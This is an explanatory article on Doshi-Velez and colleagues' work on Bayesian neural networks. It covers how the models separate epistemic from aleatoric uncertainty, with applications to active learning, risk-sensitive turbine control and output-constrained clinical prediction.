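# Finale Doshi-Velez's work on uncertainty in Bayesian deep learning

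## Two kinds of uncertainty and the model that represents them (to early 2017)

A standard neural network gives little indication of how far to trust any single prediction. Finale Doshi-Velez, a machine-learning researcher at Harvard, has worked with a changing group of co-authors on networks that estimate how uncertain their predictions are and where the uncertainty comes from. The approach is Bayesian, which means it uses probabilities to express degrees of belief and updates them with data. Doshi-Velez leads the Data to Actionable Knowledge Lab, whose stated research questions include how to characterise uncertainty in large, mixed data sets and how to fit models that help with later decisions.

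Doshi-Velez wrote all the main papers with coauthors. *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the central model for control problems, and *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) split its uncertainty into two parts. Both are by Stefan Depeweg, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato, Doshi-Velez and Steffen Udluft, in that order. Wanqian Yang is first author and Doshi-Velez last on two papers about rules for a network's outputs, *Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) and *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), by Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, examines faults in the 2016 model.

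### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of responding to a drug. The hospital may have treated thousands of similar patients, half of whom responded, or it may have treated only four, so that the model is close to guessing. A doctor might reasonably act differently in the two cases, but the figure is the same. The figure may also be unstable. In *Analyzing the role of model uncertainty for electronic health records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues cite work in which training with a different random seed was enough to change the probabilities that well-tuned networks gave for individual cases.

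Uncertainty is standardly divided into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and remains however much data of the same kind is collected. Yacoby and colleagues give the example of a patient's response to treatment, which depends on measured factors such as body-mass index and blood pressure, and also on stress, which varies from visit to visit and is not recorded. If the records contain few patients with very low blood pressure, many different response curves fit them, and data from more such patients would narrow the choice. Two patients with identical readings may still respond differently because one is under stress, and more records of the same measurements would not change that.

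The same problem arises in industry. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of turbine control, where operators restrict exploration to avoid damage. An engineer has to improve the controls using logs from a turbine already in operation, and those logs cover only some of the conditions it could meet.

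Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that even a coin toss becomes partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that extra input features can reduce uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric. If the clinic starts to record stress, for example, some of the apparent randomness in its patients goes away.

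More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty either. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Every training example has input 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. The label at input 1 equals a hidden bit. Examples at input 0 carry no information about that bit, however many there are, but a single example at input 1 reveals it. The uncertainty about the label at input 1 is epistemic, since knowing the bit would remove it, but only data from a different source can reveal the bit. If a small share η of the training examples had input 1, learning the bit would become possible but would take on the order of 1/η training examples. Turbine logs are plausibly similar, since years of normal operation may provide little information about a regime that operators avoid.

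Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the meanings researchers have given them. They say the literature conflates a model's beliefs, the noise in the data and the accuracy of the predictions. They propose starting from the decision at hand and measuring uncertainty as the loss a person expects after choosing the best available action. When the loss is the squared error of a forecast, this measure is the variance. The objection is fair, but it applies more to how researchers measure the two kinds of uncertainty than to the practical difference between having too few records and having a noisy outcome.

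### Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary neural network computes an output f(x; W) from an input x and a long list of numbers W, its weights. Training finds one setting of W that fits the data, without accounting for the alternatives. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (Charnock, Perreault-Levasseur and Lanusse, 2020) illustrates the danger with an example. Someone sees ten dice on a table, nine showing one and the tenth showing six, and never gets to roll them again. If the dice are fair, the chance of this result is 0.000017%. If each die has a 90% chance of landing on one and a 10% chance of landing on six, it is about 38%. If nine of the dice always land on one and the tenth always lands on six, it is 100%. A method that keeps only the best-fitting explanation has to choose the third, with complete certainty, after a single roll.

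A Bayesian neural network (BNN) keeps a probability distribution over the weights in place of one setting. The calculation begins with a prior, p(W), which describes the weights before any data arrive; Depeweg and colleagues gave every weight an independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Next comes the likelihood, p(D | W), the probability of the observed data D under a given setting of the weights. In the usual BNN for numerical outputs,

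y = f(x; W) + ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise, so a setting scores well if its outputs pass close to the observed ones. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

p(W | D) = p(D | W) p(W) / p(D).

To predict the output y\* for a new input x\*, the network averages over the posterior:

p(y\* | x\*, D) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, W) p(W | D) dW.

The result is the predictive distribution. In practice, one draws several weight settings from the posterior, runs the network with each, and looks at the spread of the outputs. The outputs tend to agree where data are plentiful but can differ widely where data are scarce, and this disagreement is the epistemic uncertainty.

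### Approximating the posterior

The difficult term is p(D), which requires an integral over every possible setting of the weights. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) attributes the lack of an exact solution to the complicated form of the likelihood, which contains the network itself. Evaluating the integral on a grid is also infeasible, because ten values for each of just 100 weights would give 10¹⁰⁰ points, and modern networks have millions of weights.

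Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior by simulating a particle moving over a landscape. The particle's position represents the current weights, and lower ground means higher posterior probability. As *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012) describes, the algorithm gives the particle a random momentum, follows its path in small discrete steps, and proposes the end point as the next sample. An accept-or-reject test then corrects for the errors of the discrete steps. If run for long enough, HMC yields samples from the true posterior, so researchers use it as a reference for faster methods. But it needs a lot of computation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) applied it to modern networks by spreading the sampling over hundreds of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips.

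Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The method is to choose a family of manageable distributions and then find the member closest to the posterior (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016, *Variational Inference*). The mean-field version treats all unknowns as independent, so a BNN needs only a mean and a variance for each weight. This is fast, but it ignores any dependence between weights.

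A mean-field approximation can make some variances too small and others too large. Suppose two weights each have prior variance 1, and their sum is measured nine times, each time with noise of variance 1. In the true posterior, the sum has variance 0.11 and the difference has variance 2. The best mean-field approximation gives both a variance of 0.2, so it is far too confident about the difference and not confident enough about the sum, which is the only quantity the data measured. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this for Bayesian linear regression. On new points that resemble the training data, the approximation's predictive variance is on average too large. This corrects a common belief that mean-field methods are always overconfident.

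The method behind Depeweg's papers also uses independent Gaussians, but it offers a choice in what "closest" means. Hernández-Lobato, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Black-Box α-Divergence Minimization*, measure the gap between the posterior p and its approximation q with

D_α(p, q) = [1 − ∫ p(W)^α q(W)^(1−α) dW] / [α(1 − α)].

As α approaches 0, the method becomes variational Bayes, the standard form of variational inference. This penalises q heavily for placing probability where p has little, so q tends to settle on one peak of the posterior. Larger values of α push q to cover all the peaks, even if it must also cover the low-probability regions between them. At α = 1 the method resembles expectation propagation, an older algorithm, and α = 0.5 falls between the two. Minimising this gap directly is infeasible, so the algorithm uses local comparisons, one for each data point. To save memory,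 all the points share a single average factor. The method is "black-box" because the user supplies only the likelihood and its gradients, and software can compute the gradients automatically.

Hernández-Lobato and colleagues found no setting of α that was best on every dataset. On data about molecules for solar cells, α = 0.5 gave both the lowest error and the best test log-likelihood, −0.74 against −1.39 for α near 0. (The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability a model assigned to what happened, so higher is better and misplaced confidence lowers it sharply.) On handwritten digits, α = −1 did best, with 1.33% errors against 1.44% for α = 0.5.

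### Adding a random input

A standard BNN represents aleatoric uncertainty as noise ε with the same symmetrical bell shape and width for every input. Some researchers let the width vary with x, which suits a sensor that is less accurate in some places than others. But as Yacoby and colleagues point out, the modeller must still fix the family of shapes in advance.

The BNN with latent variables (BNN+LV) puts randomness at the entrance of the network as well as at the exit:

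yₙ = f(xₙ, zₙ; W) + εₙ, with zₙ ~ N(0, γ) and εₙ ~ N(0, Σ).

Here zₙ is an unobserved number, drawn from a Gaussian separately for each data point n and independent of xₙ. It can represent pure noise or something real that nobody measured, such as the patient's stress. Yacoby and colleagues trace the idea of a BNN with a latent input to a 1999 paper by Wright. Control theorists have also long written their most general models this way, with a random disturbance inside the function. However, Depeweg and colleagues say that nobody had learned such models robustly from data.

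Because z passes through the network together with x, the network can reshape it. Two test problems from the 2016 paper show how. In the first,

y = 7 sin(x) + 3|cos(x/2)| ε, with ε ~ N(0, 1).

A network can reproduce this by multiplying z by a factor that depends on x, so that the spread is 3 at x = 0 and falls to zero at x = π. Noise whose spread changes with the input is called heteroscedastic. In the second problem, y is 10 sin(x) half of the time and 10 cos(x) otherwise, plus a little noise. At x = 0, the outcomes cluster around 0 and 10. A network with z can follow one curve when z is negative and the other when z is positive. A network with only added Gaussian noise would centre its prediction there near 5, where outcomes almost never fall, and widen the distribution to cover both clusters.

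The choice of α mattered here. When Depeweg and colleagues held the distribution of z at its prior during training, variational Bayes produced a single peak on the two-peaked problem, while α = 0.5 and α = 1 recovered both. The log-likelihoods were −3.05, −2.10 and −2.11, respectively, but the typical errors of the average predictions were nearly identical (5.12, 5.14 and 5.15), so checking only the error would have missed the failure.

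The model keeps the added noise ε alongside z because, in practice, predictions average over a finite number of samples, and without ε the predictive distribution would be a set of isolated spikes.

Training infers a distribution for every zₙ as well as for the weights. If one patient responded unusually badly, the model may conclude that z was about 2 at that visit. A prediction for a new patient does not use this. The new z\* is a separate draw, independent of the earlier ones, and the outcome that might give a clue to its value has not happened yet. The only information about z\* is therefore its prior, and the predictive distribution becomes

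p(y\* | x\*, D) = ∫∫ p(y\* | x\*, z\*, W) p(z\*) p(W | D) dz\* dW.

Past data provide knowledge of W, including how strongly z affects the outcome at each x. Averaging over W brings in the epistemic uncertainty, while z\* and ε bring in the aleatoric part. This arrangement later made it possible to derive formulas for separating the two. It relies on training to assign each effect to the right source, and Yacoby and colleagues later showed that training can fail to do this.

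### The 2017 control paper

Depeweg and colleagues presented the model at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2017. They used it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns what actions to take. The program received a fixed batch of records from a running system and could not test actions on the system itself. It trained a BNN+LV on these records to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then simulated many possible futures, drawing one W for each run and a new z at each step, and adjusted its policy (the rule for choosing actions) to lower the average cost.

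In one test, the Wet-Chicken benchmark, a canoeist paddles on a river that ends in a waterfall. Rewards rise close to the edge, but going over sends the canoe back to the start. The distribution of the canoe's next position therefore has two peaks near the waterfall. The strength of the turbulence also varies across the river. The other tests used gas-turbine data and an industrial simulator. The table gives average rewards over five runs with standard errors; values closer to zero are better. The Gaussian process is a standard Bayesian method for fitting curves. The planner in the last row used the true dynamics, so its reward is an upper bound.

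| Method | Wet-Chicken | Gas turbine | Industrial benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −2.71 ± 0.09 | −0.65 ± 0.14 | −183.5 ± 4.1 |
| Gaussian process | −3.05 ± 0.06 | −0.64 ± 0.18 | −285.2 ± 20.5 |
| BNN+LV, variational Bayes | −2.67 ± 0.10 | −0.45 ± 0.02 | −180.2 ± 0.6 |
| BNN+LV, α = 0.5 | −2.37 ± 0.01 | −0.41 ± 0.03 | −174.2 ± 1.1 |
| BNN+LV, α = 1.0 | −2.42 ± 0.01 | −0.55 ± 0.08 | −171.1 ± 2.1 |
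| Planner with true dynamics | −2.34 | not available | −145.5 |

The clearest result is on the Wet-Chicken problem. With α = 0.5 the policy came close to the upper bound, and Depeweg and colleagues describe this as, to their knowledge, the first model-based solution of a 20-year-old problem. The ordinary network had the lowest squared error in predicting the canoe's next position (1.289, against 1.347 for α = 0.5), but a much worse log-likelihood (−1.755 against −1.057) and a worse policy. The average next position is of little use near a waterfall if the canoe will either stay close to the edge or go over it.

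The industrial results warrant more caution. On the turbine task, the lead over variational Bayes is small relative to the standard errors, and the team tested the policies only in a simulation that it had trained on 40,000 real observations. On the industrial benchmark, even the best policy fell well short of the upper bound.

The policy search also minimised average cost over W and z together, so it did not distinguish a policy that was risky because the system was noisy from one that was risky because there was little data. Depeweg and colleagues named safety and efficient data collection as their next goals.

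## 2017–2018: splitting a prediction's uncertainty into two parts

In a June 2017 workshop paper, Depeweg and colleagues proposed a way to separate the uncertainty due to scarce data from the uncertainty due to a noisy system. The same four authors presented a fuller version at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2018.

The method relies on the BNN+LV's random input z. Holding the weights W fixed while redrawing z and the output noise ε gives the aleatoric spread. Drawing W from the posterior as well usually widens the spread, and the extra width is epistemic.

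### Splitting the variance

Suppose a model predicts the hourly cost of running a turbine at two untried operating points, A and B, and two settings of the model's weights are equally likely given the data. At A, one setting predicts an average cost of 10 and the other predicts 14, each with variance 4. At B, both settings predict an average of 12 with variance 8.

Depeweg and colleagues split the variance of such a prediction with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

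Var(y\* | x\*) = Var_W( E[y\* | W, x\*] ) + E_W( Var[y\* | W, x\*] ).

The subscript W means that the outer variance or average runs over weights drawn from the approximate posterior. The first term is the variance of the means. The inner average removes the variation due to z and ε, so this term is epistemic. The second term is the mean of the variances, which is aleatoric.

At A, the two means are each 2 away from 12, so the epistemic part is 4, and the aleatoric part is also 4. At B, the means are the same, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 8. The total is 8 in both cases, so it doesn't show that more data would reduce the uncertainty at A but not at B.

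### Splitting the entropy

The other split uses entropy, H = −∫ p(y) log p(y) dy, which measures how spread out a distribution is without assuming any particular shape. A prediction with two narrow, distant peaks has a large variance but a fairly low entropy. The split takes the entropy of the full prediction and subtracts the average entropy at fixed weights:

H(y\* | x\*) − E_W[ H(y\* | W, x\*) ] = I(y\*; W).

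The subtracted term is the aleatoric part. The remainder is the mutual information between the output and the weights, or how much knowing one would, on average, reduce uncertainty about the other.

If the distributions at A and B are Gaussian for each weight setting, the entropy at A is about 3.05 bits for either setting alone and 3.53 bits for the mixture. The epistemic part is the difference, about half a bit. It cannot exceed one bit here, because there are only two weight settings to tell apart. At B the entropy is about 3.55 bits whether or not the weights are known, so the epistemic part is zero.

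The two splits can disagree. For example, at a third operating point, both weight settings could predict a mean of 12, but one with variance 2 and the other with variance 14. The variance split gives the same answer as at B (epistemic 0, aleatoric 8), because its epistemic part depends only on the means. The entropy split gives a positive epistemic part, because new measurements would help show which noise level is correct. The entropy split is therefore the better guide to how much the model could learn from new data, while the variance split is enough for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

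Entropy is harder to compute than variance, which can be split using only averages of simulated outputs. There is no formula for the output entropy of a network with a random input, so the team drew many outputs and estimated the entropy from the distances between neighbouring samples. Closely packed samples indicate low entropy. This works well when the output is one or two numbers, but the team acknowledges that estimating entropy in high dimensions is difficult.

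### Checks on problems with known noise

The team first tested the entropy split on problems where the right answer was roughly known. For the heteroscedastic curve from the 2016 paper, they drew 750 inputs clustered around −4, 0 and 4, with few points in between. The epistemic part rose in the gaps, as it should, but total entropy did not reveal them because it mostly reflected the changing noise level.

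In the two-peaked problem, most of the data lay at the left of the range, and the epistemic part grew towards the right. The aleatoric part was nearly symmetric around x = 0.75, close to the point where the sine and cosine curves cross and the two peaks merge into one.

The result for the Wet-Chicken river was less obvious. After 7,500 random moves, the data were sparsest in one corner of the river, far from the waterfall, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in a corner next to the waterfall. The paper's explanation is that a canoe that goes over the edge returns to the start, whereas one at the opposite end just stops at the bank. The abrupt jump takes more data to learn than the stop, so counting nearby data points would not have shown where the model was most uncertain.

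Depeweg's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Modeling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with Bayesian Neural Networks and Latent Variables*, revisited these experiments and added tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Swapping a third of the labels between the digits 1 and 7 raised the aleatoric part for those two digits, while the uncertainty for the other digits remained mostly epistemic. Deleting 75% of the training examples of 0, 6, 8 and 9 raised the epistemic part for those digits. Rotating test images also tended to raise it, but a 9 turned upside down had very low epistemic uncertainty because it looks like a 6. A wrong prediction can have low epistemic uncertainty if the plausible weight settings agree on it.

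### Choosing which data to collect

In active learning, a program chooses which inputs to label next, usually because each label costs money or expert time. Depeweg and colleagues followed a principle from David MacKay's work of 1992, which is to choose the input whose label should most reduce the entropy of the posterior over weights. The label is unknown in advance, so the calculation averages over the values it might take:

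H(W | D) − E_y\*[ H(W | D ∪ {x\*, y\*}) ] = I(W; y\*) = H(y\* | x\*) − E_W[ H(y\* | W, x\*) ].

The left side is the expected gain in knowledge about the weights. Because the mutual information between the label and the weights is symmetric, the right side gives the same number using only the entropy of the output. This avoids retraining the model for every possible label and measuring entropy over thousands of weights. The right side is also exactly the epistemic part of the entropy split, so the most informative next input is the one with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

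In the turbine example, suppose an engineer measures a cost of 15 at A. That value is about 20 times as probable under the weight setting that predicts 14 as under the one that predicts 10, so the probability of the first setting rises from 50% to 95%. At B, both settings assign the same probability to every possible cost, so no measurement there can change the settings' probabilities.

Earlier versions of this approach did not need to split the uncertainty. A Gaussian process or an ordinary BNN with constant noise has the same aleatoric entropy at every input, so ranking inputs by total entropy gives the same order as ranking them by the epistemic part. The two rankings can differ only when the noise varies across inputs.

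The experiment compared three learners. Two used the same BNN+LV, one choosing points by epistemic uncertainty and the other by total entropy. The third was a Gaussian process, also choosing by total entropy. In each of 150 rounds, a learner picked 5 points from a fresh pool of 50, added their labels to its training data and retrained from scratch. On the two artificial problems, this doubled the training data from 750 points to 1,500. The table gives the average log-likelihood on separate test data over five repeats; higher is better.

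| Problem | BNN+LV, epistemic part | BNN+LV, total entropy | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heteroscedastic | −1.79 | −1.92 | −2.09 |
| Two-peaked | −2.04 | −2.06 | −2.86 |
| Wet-Chicken | 1.18 | 0.57 | −3.22 |

Comparing the first two columns is the fair test of the split, since those learners differ only in how they choose data. The Gaussian process cannot represent two-peaked noise, so it would have scored badly on data with such noise however well it chose. On the heteroscedastic problem, the gain of 0.13 means the model assigned about 14% more probability to a typical test outcome. The standard errors were about 0.03, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Depeweg reports that the learner that used total entropy barely improved over the 150 rounds because it kept requesting labels in noisy regions and neglected the gaps in the data.

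The two learners nearly tied on the two-peaked problem because total and epistemic uncertainty both rise towards the right of the range, where data are scarce, so both measures favoured sampling there. Splitting the uncertainty helps only when noise and epistemic uncertainty are high in different places.

The large Wet-Chicken gain depends partly on what the model had to predict. When Depeweg reran that test with only the canoe's position along the river as the output, the scores were −0.54, −0.68 and −1.80. The order stayed the same, but the split's advantage fell from 0.61 to 0.14. The comparison also lacks a learner that picks points at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from finding informative points and how much from avoiding the noisy ones that selection by total entropy favors.

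### Penalising two kinds of risk

Reinforcement learning usually aims for the lowest average cost. Risk-sensitive methods also penalize variability, typically by adding a multiple of the cost's standard deviation. That standard deviation combines the system's noise with the designer's ignorance of the system, although a designer may be willing to accept only one of them.

Depeweg and colleagues applied the variance split to the cost cₜ at each time step t and gave each part its own weight. The policy search then minimises

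J = Σₜ { E[cₜ] + √( β² Var_W(E[cₜ | W]) + γ² E_W(Var[cₜ | W]) ) },

where β sets the penalty on epistemic risk and γ the penalty on aleatoric risk. (The paper also uses γ for the variance of z, an unrelated quantity. Call that one v instead, so that z ~ N(0, v).) With β = γ, the formula reduces to the traditional penalty, applied step by step. Penalising each step is stricter than penalising the total, because large errors at different times can cancel in a sum.

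If the turbine must run at either A or B for one step, the criterion gives these values:

| Weights | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0, γ = 0 (ignore risk) | 12 | 12 |
| β = 1, γ = 1 (traditional penalty) | 14.83 | 14.83 |
| β = 1, γ = 0 (epistemic risk only) | 14 | 12 |
| β = 0, γ = 1 (aleatoric risk only) | 14 | 14.83 |

The traditional penalty cannot distinguish between the two points. A designer who distrusts the model sets γ = 0 and chooses B, where the cost varies from hour to hour but its average is certain, while a designer who wants steady running sets β = 0 and chooses A.

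To estimate the two parts, the algorithm draws M weight settings and simulates N futures with each, redrawing z and ε every time. The variance of the M average costs gives the epistemic part, and the average of the M variances gives the aleatoric part. The industrial benchmark experiment used M = 50 and N = 25. With so few futures per weight setting, some noise remains in the epistemic estimate. At B, the estimate would be about 8/25 = 0.32 instead of zero.

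### Why epistemic risk estimates model bias

A policy that looks good in simulation may fail on the real system because the model is wrong. The paper measures this model bias, for a given policy, as

b = Σₜ ( E_true[cₜ] − E_model[cₜ] )².

Nobody can compute b before running the policy, because b depends on the true average costs. The authors therefore assume that some setting of the network's weights describes the real system exactly, and that this setting is a random draw from the approximate posterior. Under that assumption, the expected value of b equals the summed epistemic variance. At point A, for instance, the model's average is 12 and the true average is either 10 or 14, so the squared error is 4 in both cases, which equals the epistemic variance.

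The 2017 workshop paper had a looser version of this result. In it, Depeweg and colleagues defined bias using absolute differences, which made epistemic risk an upper bound on the expected bias. Their criterion penalised only epistemic risk, and the 2018 paper added the weight on aleatoric risk.

The assumption matters a great deal. If the true average cost at A were 20, the squared error would be 64, but the model's epistemic variance would still be 4. The penalty can therefore miss the bias it is meant to prevent if the posterior is too narrow or the network cannot represent the real system.

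### Results on two simulators

The first test used the industrial benchmark, a simulator with features of real control problems. Two of its controls, velocity and gain, can range from 0 to 100, but the policy that collected the data mostly kept them between 40 and 60. A model trained on these 30,000 transitions therefore had little data outside that range. The team trained policies with various values of β and γ and ran each one on the simulator to measure its true cost and model bias.

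The policy that ignored risk had both high bias and high cost. In one example run, its real costs diverged from the predicted ones after about 20 of the 100 steps. With β = 4 and γ = 0, predicted and real costs stayed close and the real cost was lower. Raising β further reduced bias but raised cost, because the policy stayed closer to familiar conditions. The trade-off was best with γ = 0, and any penalty on noise made the results worse. A simpler method, which measured risk by the distance to the nearest training data, showed the same pattern but had a worse trade-off.

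The second test used a modified version of the wind turbine simulator HAWC2, with only about 5,000 transitions and little exploration. The best trade-offs came with γ = 7.5, which penalizes noise heavily. Depeweg and colleagues suggest that turbulence worsens performance in this system, so actions that make it noisier tend to be poor. If the earlier policy had already visited the noisy conditions, the model would have little epistemic uncertainty about them, and a penalty on epistemic risk would not steer the new policy away from them.

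This supports having two weights, but the evidence from the wind turbine is weak. Plots in Depeweg's thesis show the average cost of the turbine policies varying by only about 1% (roughly 912 to 920), compared with about 6% on the industrial benchmark, where squared bias also varies about fivefold. The best γ was zero in one system and large in the other, and the team found it by running finished policies on the simulator. An engineer with only a log of past operation could not do that and would have to choose γ from knowledge of the machine.

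### The choice of α

Depeweg and colleagues trained the networks for the workshop paper with α = 1. They said this seemed to give a better split but that the claim needed further study. In an appendix to the 2018 paper, they compared their results with HMC's on the heteroscedastic and two-peaked problems. The split with α = 1 agreed with HMC's, while the epistemic part vanished as α approached 0 (variational Bayes).

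This failure would be easy to miss because the network may still fit the data and the noise reasonably well. But if all its weight settings make nearly the same prediction, its epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero, as if there were almost nothing left to learn. An active learner would then have little basis for choosing points, and a penalty on epistemic risk would have almost no effect however large β was.

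Depeweg's later, more detailed comparison showed that the agreement at α = 1 was only partial. On the heteroscedastic problem, only α = 1 and HMC produced epistemic uncertainty that followed the density of the data; α = 0.5, which had given the best Wet-Chicken policy in the control paper, did not. But the plotted uncertainty reaches roughly 1 with α = 1 and only roughly 0.2 with HMC, while with variational Bayes it stays near 0.04 or below. The thesis concludes that α = 1 appears to overestimate the uncertainty.

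Overestimating epistemic uncertainty matters little for active learning, which uses only the ranking of inputs. It matters more for the risk criterion, which adds epistemic risk to a cost. A designer can offset a uniform overestimate by lowering β, but an overestimate that varies from place to place would make the policy avoid the wrong conditions.

HMC was too slow even for the largest network in the thesis's comparison, with 80 hidden units, so there was no HMC reference for the industrial simulators. Yacoby and colleagues later made a similar comparison with HMC and found that a mean-field BNN+LV could reproduce its training data well but still split the uncertainty inaccurately.

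## 2019–2020: building rules about allowed outputs into the network

In the methods of Depeweg and colleagues, only data could reduce a network's epistemic uncertainty. But experts often know something about the right output even where nobody has collected data. A doctor knows that very low blood pressure calls for treatment, and a physiotherapist knows how far a shoulder can turn. This knowledge is hard to give a BNN because its prior is a distribution over weights. The usual Gaussian prior contains no medical knowledge, and no doctor can say which of many thousands of weights should be larger so that the network recommends treatment for very low blood pressure.

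Yang, Doshi-Velez and six colleagues proposed a way around this in their 2019 workshop paper, *Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks*. The expert states a rule about outputs, and the method builds a prior that favours weights whose outputs obey it. A network with such a prior is called an output-constrained BNN (OC-BNN). Yang, Doshi-Velez and three colleagues generalised the method in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

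### What a rule can say

An output constraint restricts a network's outputs for a given set of inputs. A positive constraint specifies the allowed outputs, as in "if mean blood pressure is below 65, treat the patient", and a negative constraint specifies the forbidden ones, such as joint angles that nobody can reach. For classes, the two are interchangeable, since forbidding some classes means allowing the rest. For numerical outputs, a positive constraint is usually more informative because it points to particular values.

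A probabilistic constraint specifies a distribution for the output. Yang and colleagues illustrated this with invented hiring data in which employers hired members of one group only if their skill was at least 0.8, but hired everyone else whose skill was at least 0.2. The constraint set each person's probability of being hired equal to their skill, regardless of group. An ordinary BNN learned the unfair boundary from the data, while the OC-BNN learned a fair one.

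Because a BNN predicts a distribution over outputs, it can satisfy a constraint partly. It satisfies a constraint to within ε if, at every input where the constraint applies, it gives allowed outputs a total probability of at least 1 − ε. A hard constraint means ε = 0. The user measures ε afterwards on test inputs rather than choosing it in advance.

### From a rule to a prior

The method draws T inputs x₁, …, x_T from the region where the rule applies, runs the network on each, and scores the outputs. The constrained prior is the ordinary weight prior multiplied by these scores:

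p_C(W) ∝ p(W) × g(f(x₁; W)) × … × g(f(x_T; W)).

The function g is large for outputs that obey the rule and small for those that break it. If the expert knows the correct value, g can be a Gaussian centred on it. Suppose the target is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A network that outputs 1.2 at a sampled input then scores about 6.8 times as high as one that outputs 2.0. If each network repeats its error at five sampled inputs, the ratio is raised to the fifth power, which gives about 14,800.

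T therefore affects both the strength of the rule and how thoroughly the method checks it. If a user raises T to cover the region better, the rule also becomes harder for data to override, unless the standard deviation increases to compensate. The 2019 version of the negative constraint avoided this by averaging the penalty over the sampled inputs, but the 2020 formula multiplies the scores, whatever the type of rule.

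For classification, g is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to each possible set of class probabilities. In the 2019 clinical test, its parameters were 10 for the allowed class and 0.01 for the forbidden one. With those values, a network that gives the allowed class a probability of 0.9 scores nearly 1,000 times as high as one that gives it 0.5.

For a negative constraint, the score is exp(−γc), where c is close to 1 deep inside the forbidden region and close to 0 outside it, and γ sets the size of the penalty. Because c changes smoothly at the boundary, gradient-based training can move the network's outputs out of the region.

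The constrained prior can replace the ordinary one in any standard inference algorithm, including HMC. Most of the experiments used Stein variational gradient descent, which updates a set of weight settings simultaneously, moving them towards high posterior probability while pushing them apart so they don't all converge to the same point.

This version has to evaluate the rule throughout training on every new dataset. The 2020 paper adds an amortized version. It starts with a simple distribution over weights, such as independent Gaussians, and adjusts the distribution's parameters until as much of the network's output as possible falls in the allowed set (or, for a probabilistic constraint, until the outputs match the specified distribution). The user can then apply the learned prior to any number of datasets without evaluating the rule again. The amortized version relies on approximate formulas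 for the network's average output, which exist for regression and two-class problems.

### The 2019 tests

The clinical test used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The network predicted from nine measurements whether doctors would treat a patient for low blood pressure, and the rule was to treat whenever mean blood pressure was below 65. Yang and colleagues trained the network once on all 298,000 cases and once on only the 125,000 that the rule didn't cover.

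In the second test, on arm movements, the network used the shoulders' current position, speed and acceleration to predict four joint angles 20 frames (a sixth of a second) later. It had only 243 training examples, and the team added noise to the test data to imitate cheap wearable sensors. The negative constraint ruled out angles beyond the extremes in the recorded motions.

| Test | Measure on test data | BNN | OC-BNN |
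|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical, covered cases removed | Share of predictions breaking the rule | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| | Accuracy | 0.647 | 0.649 |
| Clinical, covered cases kept | Share of predictions breaking the rule | 0.132 | 0.126 |
| | Accuracy | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| Arm movement | Probability on impossible poses | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| | Prediction error | 7.3 | 12.1 |
| | Log-likelihood | 101 | −684 |

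(The column headings for the clinical results appear to be swapped in the original table. The figures here follow the paper's text, which attributes the large drop to the case where the team removed the covered patients.)

The clinical rule cut violations by two thirds without reducing accuracy when the network had no data on the patients concerned. When the data included those patients, the rule made almost no difference. The team considers this unsurprising, since enough data should outweigh any prior.

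The movement results are less favourable than the paper suggests. In the caption, the team calls the two models' predictive performance "similar", but the OC-BNN's error was two thirds higher and its log-likelihood was far lower. If the log-likelihoods are sums over the 142 test examples, the OC-BNN's probability density for a typical outcome was about 1/250 of the ordinary BNN's. The OC-BNN avoided impossible poses but often assigned high probability to a possible pose that was wrong. One plausible cause is the penalty γ, which the team set to 10,000.

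### The 2020 tests

The NeurIPS paper again used intensive care data, this time with 405,000 training cases and two new rules. Under the first, doctors should act if a patient has high creatinine, high blood urea nitrogen and low urine output, which are signs of kidney trouble. Under the second, they should act if a patient has high lactate and low bicarbonate. The team again removed the training cases that the rules covered, then sampled 5,000 points from the covered region and measured the share of predictions that broke a rule. Building the rules into the network reduced that share from 0.783 to 0.136.

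Accuracy on test patients fell from 0.738 to 0.706, while the F1 score rose from 0.222 to 0.290. (F1 combines the share of treated patients the model finds with the share of its treatment predictions that are right.) Yang and colleagues describe the OC-BNN as matching the standard network, which is roughly fair. But both F1 scores are low, and the large drop in violations was measured on sampled points, not real patients.

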